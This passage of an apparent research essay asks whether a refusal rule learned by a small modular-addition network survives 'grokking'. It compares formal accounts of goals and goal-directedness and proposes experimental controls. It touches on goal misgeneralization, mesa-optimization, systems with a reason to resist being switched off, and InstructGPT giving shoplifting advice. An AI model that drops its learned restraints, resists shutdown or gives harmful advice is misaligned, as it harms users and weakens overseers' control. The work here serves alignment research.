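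The same method can identify what the mouse values for its own sake. The mouse adapts to changes in how slippery the ice is only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, and it stops adapting when position no longer matters. Its interest in the cheese isn't explained by anything the cheese leads to, so the cheese is what it ultimately values. This account's strength is that it turns a vague question about purposes into an experiment that accidental success doesn't pass.

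A trained addition network fails the test because its weights no longer change. Most systems trained by reinforcement learning also fail. Kenton and colleagues hold that a frozen policy generally isn't an agent, because it won't respond to a change in what its actions do, but that the policy and its training process together are an agent. They treat thermostats the same way, since a thermostat would keep switching on a heater that had started to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that. Butlin disagrees about frozen policies, because their outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

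Training matters here because grokking happens during training. If the experimenter changed which outputs earn a low loss, training would produce a different network, so the network and its training process together might count as an agent. Even then, the agent's goal wouldn't be refusal. If the loss no longer depended on whether the network refuses forbidden pairs, training would stop favoring refusals. By the test that identified the cheese, low loss is the ultimate objective and refusal is only a means to it. The same is true of giving the smaller root.

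Kenton and Kumar also worked on the paper that contains the Gopher example, so the two accounts needn't conflict. That paper classifies failures, while the other account identifies systems whose influence on the world is directed at something.

### Policies and what is inside them

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, thinks the field has made it too easy to associate reinforcement learning with agents. He argues that training of any kind produces a policy, which may or may not be an agent. Researchers were already calling such policies "agents" in the 1990s, before modern deep learning, so the name isn't based on findings about what happens inside large networks. Researchers need to study a given policy to find out whether it plans ahead or represents a goal.

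Turner leans toward the view that reinforcement learning can organize a pretrained model's abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he considers the evidence weak. A counterargument is that rewards are often sparse, so a system may have to learn long chains of useful steps before it receives any reward, whereas supervised training corrects every output separately. This is a reason to expect more goal-directed machinery from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that any particular policy has it. Turner's point also applies to anyone who hopes to defend an output rule as a stand-in for a goal by switching training methods.

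In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) had already argued that a system counts as an optimizer only if it explicitly represents the objective that guides its search through possible outputs, plans or policies. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

They also separate the objective that a system uses in its search from its behavioral objective, the one that its conduct appears to optimize. Almost anything has a behavioral objective. For example, a brick achieves a perfect score if the score is defined as 1 when the brick does what it does and 0 otherwise. A similar score can be defined for any table of outputs, including one with refusals on random pairs. This is a danger for the permissive account, so Shah and colleagues require that the task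 be non-trivial, though they leave that term undefined.

The best reason to care about an internal objective is that it helps predict what an agent will do in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red, so reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that searches for routes to red things will reach them, even by routes it never took in training. We could predict where it will go from its internal objective but not from a record of its past outputs.

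Nanda and colleagues found that the addition network scores every candidate answer, and the highest-scoring one is taken as its answer. This isn't enough to meet the definition of an optimizer, because the scores are the network's output, computed in a single pass, and the selection happens afterwards. If scoring candidates were enough, every classifier would be an optimizer, and Hubinger and colleagues state that image classifiers generally aren't. Combination refusal adds only a count of how many operands belong to the set, and a tie-break adds some way to favor one root over another. Neither needs a search, and the network is small enough that researchers could inspect it to check. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether search is either necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives, so finding none wouldn't settle every dispute about goals.

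### When a choice amounts to a preference

An example in Shah and colleagues shows why identifying a preference requires choices from different sets of options. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. The first time, she took a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop day flight at 8. The second time, she again took the non-stop night flight, which was priced at 8, over alternatives at 5 and 7. Alice likes cheap flights and dislikes flying at night, but she hates stops most of all, so both times she took the only non-stop flight.

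The assistant looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that reproduce Alice's choices. Her own weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant finds 1, −5 and 2, which reproduce both of her choices but favor expensive flights at night. On the next list, it books the worst flight by her standards. Her choice between a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both non-stop, would have ruled out the assistant's weights.

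The tie-break rule provides even less information. The 112 nonzero numbers modulo 113 form 56 separate pairs of roots, so the rule chooses between 11 and 102 but never between 11 and 12. More than 10¹⁶⁵ rankings of the 112 numbers agree with all 56 choices, and there are no other pairs of roots that could distinguish between those rankings.

Overlapping sets of accepted answers would at least make a test possible. Suppose a task accepts a + b or either of the next two numbers. For a sum of 8 the accepted answers are 8, 9 and 10, and for a sum of 9 they are 9, 10 and 11. A network that always gives the middle number picks 9 over 10 for the first sum and 10 over 9 for the second, so no strict ranking of the numbers explains both choices. A network that always gives the smallest number fits a ranking from smallest to largest, and the experimenter can leave some sets out of training and check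 whether that ranking predicts its choices from them. A network could probably learn either rule, but only the rule of giving the smallest number looks like a preference.

Under combination refusal, the options are always the 113 numbers and "refuse". The experimenter can shrink the set by blocking "refuse" and taking the highest-scoring number, but this doesn't test for a preference. Any list of scores ranks its entries, so removing the top entry always promotes the next one, and the consistency comes from how the experimenter reads the output. To learn anything about the network's own choices, the experimenter has to vary which answers the task accepts.

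### Why values need conflicts

Conflicts between values matter because standards that always lead to the same action are impossible to tell apart. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human judgments to be helpful, truthful and harmless. For most questions, a helpful answer is also harmless. But the two standards conflicted when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the model gave detailed advice.

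This might be goal misgeneralization. If training consisted mostly of harmless questions, "give an informative answer" would fit it as well as "give an informative answer unless it does harm". But OpenAI had told the people who judged the answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they might have approved of this answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judgments on such questions were inconsistent. Shah and colleagues leave the case open. A conflict therefore shows which standard prevails, but to tell whether training failed, one must also know what it rewarded in such conflicts.

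The training labels in combination refusal make "refuse" the only correct answer to a forbidden pair, so the task involves no conflict between answering correctly and holding back, although it appears to. The network also gives up nothing by refusing, whereas the systems Soares worries about have a reason to resist being switched off. Weight decay may push the network toward dropping the rule, but this pressure comes from the training procedure rather than from any goal the network has.

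A hypothetical extension of the experiment comes somewhat closer. The experimenter adds a symbol for the operation and trains the network on both addition and multiplication. Refusals appear only in the addition examples, and the multiplication examples leave out every pair from the set of 36. When the network is then given one of these pairs with the multiplication symbol, its training to refuse the pair conflicts for the first time with its training to give products. A refusal would show that the rule extends beyond addition. The simplest explanation would still be that the part of the network that detects the set ignores the operation symbol. Showing that "value" is the better description would require tests in more varied situations.

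The tie-break involves no conflict, because both roots are correct and favoring one never reduces accuracy. An experimenter could create a conflict by making the smaller root available only if another answer is wrong, but that would require outputs that affect one another, and the outputs in a table of independent sums don't.

| Account | What it requires | Combination refusal | Smaller-root tie-break |
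|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Competent performance of a non-trivial task without tuning | A goal, if the task counts as non-trivial | A goal, on the same condition |
| Langosco and colleagues | Goal-directed behavior in an environment with a separate reward | Ability and aim hard to separate | Ability and aim hard to separate |
| Dretske, as Butlin presents him | Learned outputs in response to states that track the environment | An action, if an internal state tracks the set | An action, if an internal state tracks the sum |
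| Butlin | Learning that is sensitive to the effects of outputs on later inputs | A function but no goal | A function but no goal |
| Kenton and colleagues | Adaptation if actions had different effects | No goal in the frozen network; during training, at most the goal of low loss | The same |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Internal search guided by a represented objective | No internal objective needed | No internal objective needed |
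| Preference | A ranking that predicts choices from different sets of options | No, since the options never vary | No, since each root has only one competitor |
| Value | A standard that holds across situations and in conflicts | No, since the labels settle the only conflict | No, since nothing competes with the choice |

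## Scoring an output rule with a measure of goal-directedness

Under most of the accounts of goals discussed so far, a system either has a goal or doesn't. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a numerical measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with goals when doing so helps us predict its behavior. An experimenter could compute MEG at every stage of training in a grokking experiment, but in the addition task it is equivalent to accuracy on a different scale.

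### How MEG works

The calculation begins with a guess about what the system is trying to achieve. The guess takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each average utility that a system could attain, one then finds the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. This produces a family of policies that runs from perfect pursuit of the utility through random choice to perfect avoidance, so a clumsy pursuer has a match in the family too. Finally, one picks the member that best predicts the observed behavior and checks how much better it predicts than a uniform guess:

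MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( ln π′(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π′ ranges over the family, s is what the system observes at a decision, d is the option it takes and n is the number of options. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E averages over what happens when the system follows its actual policy. For a single decision, each member of the family gives option d a probability proportional to exp(β·U), where U is the expected utility of d. The number β sets how strongly the policy favors options with higher expected utility, and β = 0 gives random choice.

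In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also moves toward the cheese with probability 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting each direction with probability 0.5 gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does a mouse that always runs away, because its behavior is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

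### Scores for the refusal task

Combination refusal has 114 possible outputs, the 113 numbers and "refuse". In this constructed example, the utility is 1 if the network gives the correct sum on an allowed pair or refuses a forbidden one, and 0 otherwise. Exactly one output per pair earns the 1. The most random policy with average utility u gives that output probability u and each of the other 113 outputs probability (1 − u)/113. If the network is right with probability q, the best match is u = q, and the definition becomes

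MEG = ln 114 + q·ln q + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/113).

Perfect behavior scores ln 114 = 4.74, the upper bound MacDermott and colleagues prove for a single decision with 114 options. At q = 0.9, the score is 4.736 − 0.095 − 0.703 = 3.94. At chance (q = 1/114), it is 0.

| Behavior of the network | What earns utility | MEG in nats per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sums and refusals | Task and rule together | 4.74 |
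| Right on 90% of pairs | Task and rule together | 3.94 |
| Correct sums, no refusals | Task and rule together | 3.93 |
| Random outputs | Task and rule together | 0 |
| Correct sums and refusals | The rule alone | 0.49 |
| Correct sums, no refusals | The rule alone | Less than 0.01 |

The formula depends on the network only through q, and above chance the score rises with accuracy. Whether the errors are spread evenly doesn't affect the score, because the policies in the family treat all wrong outputs alike. A network that adds perfectly and never refuses is right on 11,473 of the 12,769 pairs, or 89.9%, so it scores almost the same as one that makes scattered errors on a tenth of the table. An experimenter testing whether a restraint survived needs to tell these two networks apart.

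Scoring the rule alone does distinguish them. The utility is then 1 for refusing a forbidden pair and for giving any number, right or wrong, on an allowed pair. Perfect obedience scores only 0.49, because 113 of the 114 outputs satisfy the rule on nearly 90% of the pairs, and a goal that is easy to satisfy gives little evidence that anything is pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a small grid world, where an optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 with one goal square to 16.8 with three, although it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. The gap between 0.49 and 4.74 therefore doesn't mean that the network pursues the rule less strongly than the sums. Simply counting how often the network complies would have detected the missing refusals just as well.

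The tie-break rule's score depends heavily on which utility function is guessed at the start. On pairs with two square roots, a network that always gives the smaller root scores ln 113 = 4.73 if only the smaller root earns utility, and ln(113/2) = 4.03 if either root does. The difference is ln 2, the value of one binary choice. If the network instead gives the smaller root 80% of the time and the larger root otherwise, it scores 3.28 on the smaller-root utility and still 4.03 on the either-root utility. The comparison then favors "give a root", even though the network clearly leans toward the smaller one. A utility function that ranks the larger root just below the smaller, with wrong numbers far behind, can bring the same network's score close to 4.23.

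### A utility function for any table

Suppose someone fills each of the table's 12,769 cells with one of 114 outputs, chosen uniformly at random, and trains a network until it has memorized the table. One can then give utility 1 to the output in each cell and 0 to any other, much as the brick described by Hubinger and colleagues scores perfectly at doing what it does. Under this utility function the network scores 4.74, the same as the network that adds and refuses correctly.

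This is a special case of an argument by Rohin Shah, who led the paper with the Gopher example. Many people had taken coherence arguments to show that advanced AI will pursue goals. According to these arguments, a system must act as if it maximized expected utility, or else some other strategy would certainly do better. Shah replied that the same construction makes any policy a utility maximizer, even that of a robot that only twitches. He does expect people to build goal-directed AI, but for other reasons.

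*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a response to Shah, reduces his case to two premises: any behavior maximizes some utility function, and not all behavior is goal-directed. It follows that maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The response accepts the reasoning as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

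MacDermott and colleagues recognize this problem in their measure. Given a rich enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own actions, so they expect little insight from scoring a language model on its output text. They avoid the problem by scoring a system on other variables, such as the states of its environment. The addition network has no environment, so only its outputs can be scored. The problem comes from applying MEG to this task, and the measure may still be useful elsewhere.

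### Limiting what counts as a utility function

One reply to Shah is that coherence concerns utility over only some kinds of things. The post *a simple toy coherence theorem* describes a system that moves from state to state over several steps, with utility only for the state it ends in. Suppose the system could move to any state at every step but always stays where it is. It then chooses whichever state it starts in over all the others, which is optimal only if all states are equally good. Calling the system a maximizer therefore rules out this behavior unless it is indifferent between all states. If the system could also earn utility along the way, any policy would be optimal for some choice of rewards.

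This is a good answer to Shah's argument for systems that act over time, but it doesn't work for the addition task, which has a single step. If the final state is just the output symbol, the network outputs 13 rather than 37 for some input pairs and 37 rather than 13 for others, though both are always available. The same is true of any two outputs, so the only utility function that fits is one that values all outputs equally, and a network that adds perfectly looks incoherent. If the final state also includes the input pair, different pairs can never lead to the same final state. The network's choices then can't conflict, and every possible table of answers maximizes some utility function.

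MEG also changes sharply with what utility is allowed to depend on. When utility can depend only on the output symbol, the best score for the correct network is about 0.16, nearly all of it because "refuse" is more common than any single number. When utility can also depend on the pair, every table scores 4.74. When utility depends only on which pair comes next, the score is 0, because a system can't be goal-directed toward something it doesn't affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove. None of these choices distinguishes a network with a goal from a table of answers.

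Another reply is to penalize complicated utility functions. The table of die rolls takes about 87,000 bits to write down, while combination refusal needs about 98 bits to specify the 36 symbols, plus a short program for addition, so a penalty on length would easily separate the two. But the rule "always answer 37" would receive a smaller penalty than either, and it is a poor candidate for a goal.

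### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) makes better use of length by comparing two descriptions of the same behavior. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description gives a utility function and assumes that the system mostly takes the best available action. In the general version of the method, a description of ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), and Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. Describing the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, as a device takes a long list of numbers, but the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short. A thermostat is a borderline case because its device description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as its agent description, "keep the room near the set temperature".

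The experiments used a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The agent descriptions covered four goals, one for each balloon, and the device descriptions treated each move as a reaction to the last move and the cell ahead. Each kind of description got a score in nats for how poorly it predicted an object's path, so lower was better. For an object that went straight to one balloon, the agent descriptions scored 11.3 and the device descriptions 18.2. For an object that followed the walls, the scores were 45.6 and 20.1, so the method classed it as a device. An observer might have described the second object as wanting to avoid walls, but that wasn't one of the four goals.

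In the grid, naming a balloon takes very few bits, and the balloon and the layout of the walls together determine every step of a long route. The addition task has no such layout, so the utility function has to contain the whole rule. A device description of the network would be "refuse if both operands are in the set, otherwise add", and an agent description would be "utility 1 for refusing if both operands are in the set, otherwise for adding". These are nearly the same length, so the odds stay close to even however many answers the experimenter observes, as with the thermostat.

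Orseau and colleagues openly make the probability relative to the observer's assumptions. In this task the verdict depends entirely on those assumptions, so an experimenter could easily get a confident one by accident. Suppose the list of possible goals includes the correct rule, while the devices are lookup tables with a separate entry for each pair, like the grid devices with their separate entry for each situation. With the formulas of Orseau and colleagues, 100 correct answers on different pairs then take ln 101 = 4.6 nats to describe as an agent's and 100 × ln 114 = 474 nats to describe as a device's, so the network is an agent with near certainty. If the experimenter instead gives the rule to the devices and arbitrary tables to the agents, the network is a device with near certainty.

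### Sampling reward functions

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a particular goal by averaging over many. They compare two ways of producing a policy at random. One is to draw the policy directly, with every policy equally likely. The other is to draw a reward function and then take a policy that is optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy π is the ratio

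G = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

A policy that is optimal for many reward functions has a ratio above 1. In another version, only some of the possible steps carry reward. Xu and Rivera treat these sparse rewards as simpler and expect them to favor policies that look far ahead.

They estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In random environments with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and could reach more states. This makes sense when good rewards may be anywhere, since a system that stops at once will rarely find the best ones.

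Xu and Rivera also tried a loose analogue on a language model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They fine-tuned some copies with a loss on every token and others with a loss on one random token per sequence. A classifier trained on the models' internal activations could still separate the two kinds when the fine-tuning data changed. They call this evidence preliminary. It shows only that the classifier could detect how densely the training signal had covered the text, and the link between that density and goals is an assumption.

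For the addition table, one can calculate the ratio exactly without a classifier. If one draws a random reward for each of the 114 outputs on each pair, every output is equally likely to have the highest reward and so be the one the optimal policy gives. All 114^12,769 possible tables are therefore equally likely, just as they are when one draws the table directly, so G = 1 for each of them. This includes the network that adds and refuses correctly, the table of die rolls, and a network that always answers 37. Sparse rewards don't change this if ties are broken at random, because the outputs for each pair are still interchangeable. Xu and Rivera also assign G = 1 to a policy about which nothing is known. The ratio could vary in the random environments because some actions led to more places than others, but in the addition task no output leads anywhere.

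## Tracking the rule through the transition

None of these measures can distinguish a goal from a table of answers, so an experimenter who wants to know whether an output rule survives grokking has to count answers instead. A single accuracy curve can fail to show whether the rule survived.

In operand refusal, the network must refuse if either operand is one of ten residues. With 30% of the pairs in training, as in the main runs of Nanda and colleagues, 8,938 pairs remain for testing, and about 1,512 of them contain a forbidden operand. Before the transition, a network that recognizes the ten symbols but can't add will refuse all 1,512 and guess the rest, for an overall accuracy of about 18%. If it then learns to add perfectly but stops refusing altogether, it gets the other 7,426 pairs right and scores 83%. A graph of overall accuracy would look like ordinary grokking that stopped a little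 short of 100%, even though compliance with the refusal rule fell from 100% to zero.

### Four counts at every checkpoint

Researchers who study grokking save checkpoints (copies of the network's weights) at regular intervals. At each checkpoint, the experimenter should separate the held-out pairs that the rule allows from those it forbids. Among the allowed pairs, the share of correct sums measures capability and the share of refusals measures over-refusal. Among the forbidden pairs, the share of refusals measures compliance and the share of correct sums measures competent violations. The remaining outputs in both groups are wrong numbers.

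The table gives these counts for six constructed networks under combination refusal, where the network must refuse if both operands belong to a set of 36. That rule forbids about 907 of the held-out pairs and allows 8,031.

| Behavior on held-out pairs | Capability | Over-refusal | Compliance | Competent violations | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses sums, refuses correctly | 1% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 11% |
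| Adds and refuses correctly | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Adds everywhere, never refuses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Adds on allowed pairs, gives wrong numbers on forbidden ones | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Adds, but refuses if either operand is in the set | 52% | 48% | 100% | 0% | 57% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |

A network that adds everywhere has the same overall accuracy and compliance as one that gives wrong numbers on forbidden pairs. They differ only in competent violations, which are correct sums on forbidden pairs, and only the first network resembles what Soares is worried about. Someone who recorded capability alone would think the network that refuses whenever either operand is in the set was bad at arithmetic. Blocking its "refuse" output would show whether it can do the sums it refuses.

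The experimenter needs the same counts for the training pairs. About 389 of those are forbidden, and a network can memorize all of those refusals without refusing any new pairs.

It is best to define the transition before looking at any results. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, counts a run as grokked once held-out accuracy has stayed at or above 98% for three checks in a row, and dates the transition to the first step at which accuracy reaches 90%. That works well for capability. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, instead uses the best held-out accuracy a run reaches. This would be a bad way to score a rule, because a network that followed the rule for a while and then stopped would count as a success.

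The measurements should also continue well past the transition. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes networks whose held-out accuracy falls late in training while training accuracy stays perfect. If capability and compliance both fall at that point, the network hasn't dropped the rule selectively.

Adding a rule also leaves less data for learning addition. Under combination refusal, only about 3,442 of the 3,831 training pairs still have their sum as the target. The delay before grokking depends heavily on the amount of data, so the rule may postpone the transition just by reducing the number of addition examples. A comparison run without the rule should therefore leave out the forbidden pairs instead of including them with their sums.

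### Smooth changes that look sudden

Accuracy only records whether an answer passes a threshold, and this can make a gradual change look abrupt. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, demonstrate this in a case simple enough to solve exactly. A linear "student" network learns to copy a linear "teacher" from random inputs. Its outputs are continuous numbers, so the researchers count an answer as correct when its squared error is below a threshold ε. With one output, held-out accuracy depends on the held-out loss L through

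accuracy = erf(√(ε / 2L)),

where erf is the error function from statistics. When L is 100 times ε, accuracy is 8%. It is 25% when L is ten times ε, 68% when they are equal, and 95% when L is a quarter of ε. The loss can fall smoothly the whole way, and nothing special happens to the network as it passes ε. The training loss passes ε earlier because training pushes it down directly. With 0.9 input dimensions for every training example, the held-out loss stays about 380 times higher late in training, so accuracy on new inputs arrives long after accuracy on old ones. This student groks without any change in how it solves the task.

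The result doesn't carry over completely to modular addition, where the held-out loss itself drops suddenly. Levi and colleagues also note that accuracy isn't usually such a direct function of loss. But the warning applies fully to refusal, because a network refuses only if "refuse" scores higher than every number. In a constructed example, the margin between "refuse" and the highest-scoring number is normally distributed across forbidden pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its average falls steadily from 6 to −6 over 12,000 steps. Compliance stays above 97% for the first 5,000 steps, then falls to about 2% over the next 2,000. An experimenter who plotted only compliance would report a collapse, even though the average margin fell at a constant rate throughout.

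A study should therefore report the average margin alongside the four counts, as well as the log-probability of "refuse" on forbidden pairs and on allowed pairs. If the margin was already shrinking long before the transition, the jump in capability probably didn't cause the loss of the rule.

Measurements of a network's internals can be misleading when they come from a single run. *A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) measured loop-like structure in the internal representations of twelve networks learning modular addition or multiplication. The measure fell across the transition in ten runs and rose in the other two, so a study of only one run would have had a one-in-six chance of reporting the opposite of the usual pattern.

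### How many runs

Ootani's study gives the best reason to repeat runs. It trained a small transformer (11,856 parameters) on arithmetic with moduli up to 10, and reported how often networks grokked over ten or more random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Three striking patterns in Ootani's early runs, including one in which a graphics processor seemed to suppress grokking, disappeared with more seeds. Even changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of additions and therefore the rounding errors, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 pairs of runs with the same seed, though the average rate of grokking did not detectably change.

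These networks had already learned from some English text and generalized soon after they memorized, so they are not typical of grokking, but the statistics still apply. If 8 of 10 networks lose a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Ootani treats differences of less than 30 percentage points between groups of ten as noise, and recommends comparing pairs of runs that share a seed, so that only the condition under test differs.

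It helps to control each source of randomness separately. In *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026) used one seed to split the pairs into training and held-out data, and ten others for the network and the optimizer. Training ten networks on one split shows how much the starting weights matter, but not whether the split was unusual. A refusal experiment adds a third random choice, the forbidden set, and should vary all three.

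A run without a sudden transition would be a valuable comparison. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) shows that restricting a network's architecture to suit modular addition can greatly shorten the delay before generalization, or even remove it. If the rule disappears just as often in networks that generalize early, the suddenness of the transition isn't what destroys it. The comparison is imperfect because a restricted architecture may also make the rule harder to represent. Adding training data also shortens the delay, without changing the architecture.

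### The nearest existing experiments

Searches of preprints and the wider web found no experiment that follows a constraint through grokking. One could still exist under another name, perhaps in work on poisoned training examples or on rules with exceptions, because the literature is large. Bertolotti and Cazzola still had 241 articles after the first screening for their survey. Titles can also mislead, as in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026), where "misalignment" refers to regions of low loss rather than to goals.

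*SafeEvo* (2026), the nearest match, tracked the circuits responsible for refusal in the base version of the language model Llama-3-8B over the first several checkpoints of supervised safety training. The circuits changed gradually. This shows that researchers can follow refusal through training, but the experiment involved no grokking, so it doesn't show the effect of a leap in capability.

Without a direct result, the best guide is research on networks that learn more than one thing at a time. In training, an output rule is a second task, which the network learns earlier or later depending on how simple the rule is and how many training examples show it.

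### When a rule is cheaper than a list

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) turn the idea that weight decay favors the more efficient solution into a quantitative theory. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores for the right answers with small weights. They measured the efficiency of memorization by training networks with p = 113 on completely random answers, which can only be memorized. For the general method, they used networks trained on so much data that the method produced almost all of their output. Memorizing more examples required larger weights to reach the same scores, while the general method needed weights of the same size regardless of the number of examples.

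There should therefore be a critical amount of data below which memorizing is more efficient. The researchers took networks that had already grokked and continued training them on a small part of the data. When that part was small enough, held-out accuracy fell to nearly zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay didn't change the amount of data at which this happened. They also trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, slightly above their estimate of the critical amount, and at least six of these ended with middling accuracy. This outcome didn't strictly follow from the theory, but the researchers used the theory to decide where to look for it.

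Varma and colleagues don't discuss refusal, but their reasoning suggests that a refusal rule has its own critical size. For a forbidden set of k symbols, a general detector has to mark each symbol in each of the two positions, which takes about 2k adjustments. Memorizing the refusals takes one adjustment for each forbidden training pair, or about 0.3k². By this crude count, the two methods take equally many adjustments at k ≈ 7. With k = 4, memorizing takes about five adjustments and the detector takes eight, so the network would probably memorize the refusals and add on unseen forbidden pairs. With k = 36, memorizing takes 389 adjustments and the detector takes 72, so the network should learn the general rule. The true crossover could be well away from 7, but an experimenter can look for one by testing forbidden sets of several sizes.

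Ungrokking also suggests that a rule may disappear for lack of examples, whether or not the network's capability changes. If the experimenter removes the refusal examples once the network can add, the remaining data still support addition but no longer support the rule.

The theory depends on weight decay, yet some networks grok without it, and *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between weight size and delayed generalization as still unclear. Varma and colleagues also attribute the sharp transition to the absence of any circuit intermediate between memorization and the general method, but a network with a rule can easily have intermediate solutions, such as a general method for addition combined with a memorized list of refusals.

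### Two tasks in one network

Xu trained transformers on two or three operations modulo 97 at once, with most of the network shared and a separate output layer for each operation. With three operations and the strongest weight decay, one model learned multiplication at step 17,900, the sum of two squares at 24,800 and addition at 30,500. Another model, trained with the same settings but a different seed, learned all three between steps 12,300 and 13,900.

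Xu describes a consistent order, with multiplication first, then squares, then addition. This order holds in all three runs at the strongest weight decay but, according to the paper's data, in only 6 of the 15 three-operation runs that generalized. The others contain ties and reversals, and in one run all three operations passed 90% at the same step. With two operations, the average gap between them was usually 200 steps or less, while grokking time varied between seeds by hundreds or thousands of steps.

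If a network learned addition 12,600 steps before a refusal rule, the gap between addition and multiplication in Xu's slowest run at that setting, it would spend those steps correctly adding unseen forbidden pairs. An experimenter who stopped training a few thousand steps before the network began to refuse could report a small sharp left turn. With another seed, the network might learn the refusal rule first. Xu's operations each had their own output, but "refuse" has to outscore the sums in a single output layer. Compliance with the rule might therefore dip for a while as the sums' scores rise, even if the network's detector for the forbidden set is unchanged.

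Networks can also learn exceptions before the general rule. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 after replacing a share of the training answers with random wrong ones. Early in training, the networks fitted the wrong answers faster than the right ones. Liu and Lu found the same order on images of handwritten digits, and suggest that a wrong answer changes the weights more when the network trains on all its data at once. High compliance with an output rule on training pairs before the network can add is therefore weak evidence that it has learned the rule well, since networks also fit arbitrary errors early.

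Liu and Lu also found that some networks trained with 80% wrong answers performed badly on new sums, but became nearly perfect when only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights was kept. These networks had learned addition, but what they had memorized was masking it. A network's ability to add forbidden pairs might be hidden in the same way, so a low rate of competent violations doesn't show that it can't add them.

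Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, found much of the same structure before the transition. He trained networks with one hidden layer on 30% of the sums modulo 97, using 15 seeds. When a network first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs, it got essentially none of the held-out pairs right. He then read off each neuron's main frequency and phases and replaced its weights with perfect waves with the same frequency and phases. The rebuilt networks got 85% of held-out pairs right on average. Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1%, so the waves alone don't explain the result.

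Some of that 85% must come from the clean-up, because the original networks couldn't use the parts of the algorithm they already had. The method also failed on networks with a different activation function, tanh, even though those networks learned to add. But if most of the algorithm is in place at memorization, a checkpoint from just before the transition doesn't show the rule in a network without the capability. The experimenter needs checkpoints from the start of training, and should look for an early detector of the forbidden set as carefully as for early addition.

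Weight decay can remove a rule that the network has only memorized. Doshi and colleagues found that it removes memorized exceptions by turning the neurons that hold them into neurons that help with addition. Batch normalization leaves those neurons in place but reduces their output. A rule that disappears at one setting of weight decay but persists without it may have been only a memorized list, so experiments should test each rule at several settings, including zero if the network still groks there.

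Even a compliance curve that rises at the expected time doesn't show what the network has learned. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to combine invented facts, much as one combines "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". In one condition, accuracy on unseen combinations rose late, as in normal grokking, but the networks' middle layers no longer represented the linking person. These networks could memorize new facts but couldn't combine them with the old ones. The architecture was special and the task involved no arithmetic, but the result is still a reason, when studying a refusal rule, to leave some kinds of forbidden pair out of training entirely and check whether the network refuses those too.

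### The control rule

Everything so far would apply equally to a rule that nobody would associate with alignment, such as printing a star for certain even numbers. An experiment needs a rule like this as a control, and it should match the refusal rule in everything the network can detect.

In modular addition, a control task can match the refusal task exactly. In a constructed example, a network adding modulo 113 must refuse when both operands lie between 0 and 35. In the control, it must print a star when both operands are even numbers from 0 to 70. Although the refusal rule could be read as caution about a dangerous region and the star only marks even numbers, doubling every number in the refusal table, modulo 113, produces the control table. The pair 3 and 20, which the network must refuse, becomes 6 and 40, which gets a star. The sum 50 + 60 = 110 becomes 100 + 7 = 107, which is also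 correct.

The two tables are the same task under different names, so the symmetry that Mohamadi and colleagues proved means that training on either produces statistically the same networks, apart from the names. If refusals disappear at the transition in 70% of a very large number of runs, stars will disappear in 70% too. Any difference found in an experiment with ten seeds for each rule would be due to chance or a bug, so the matched control is useful for measuring noise.

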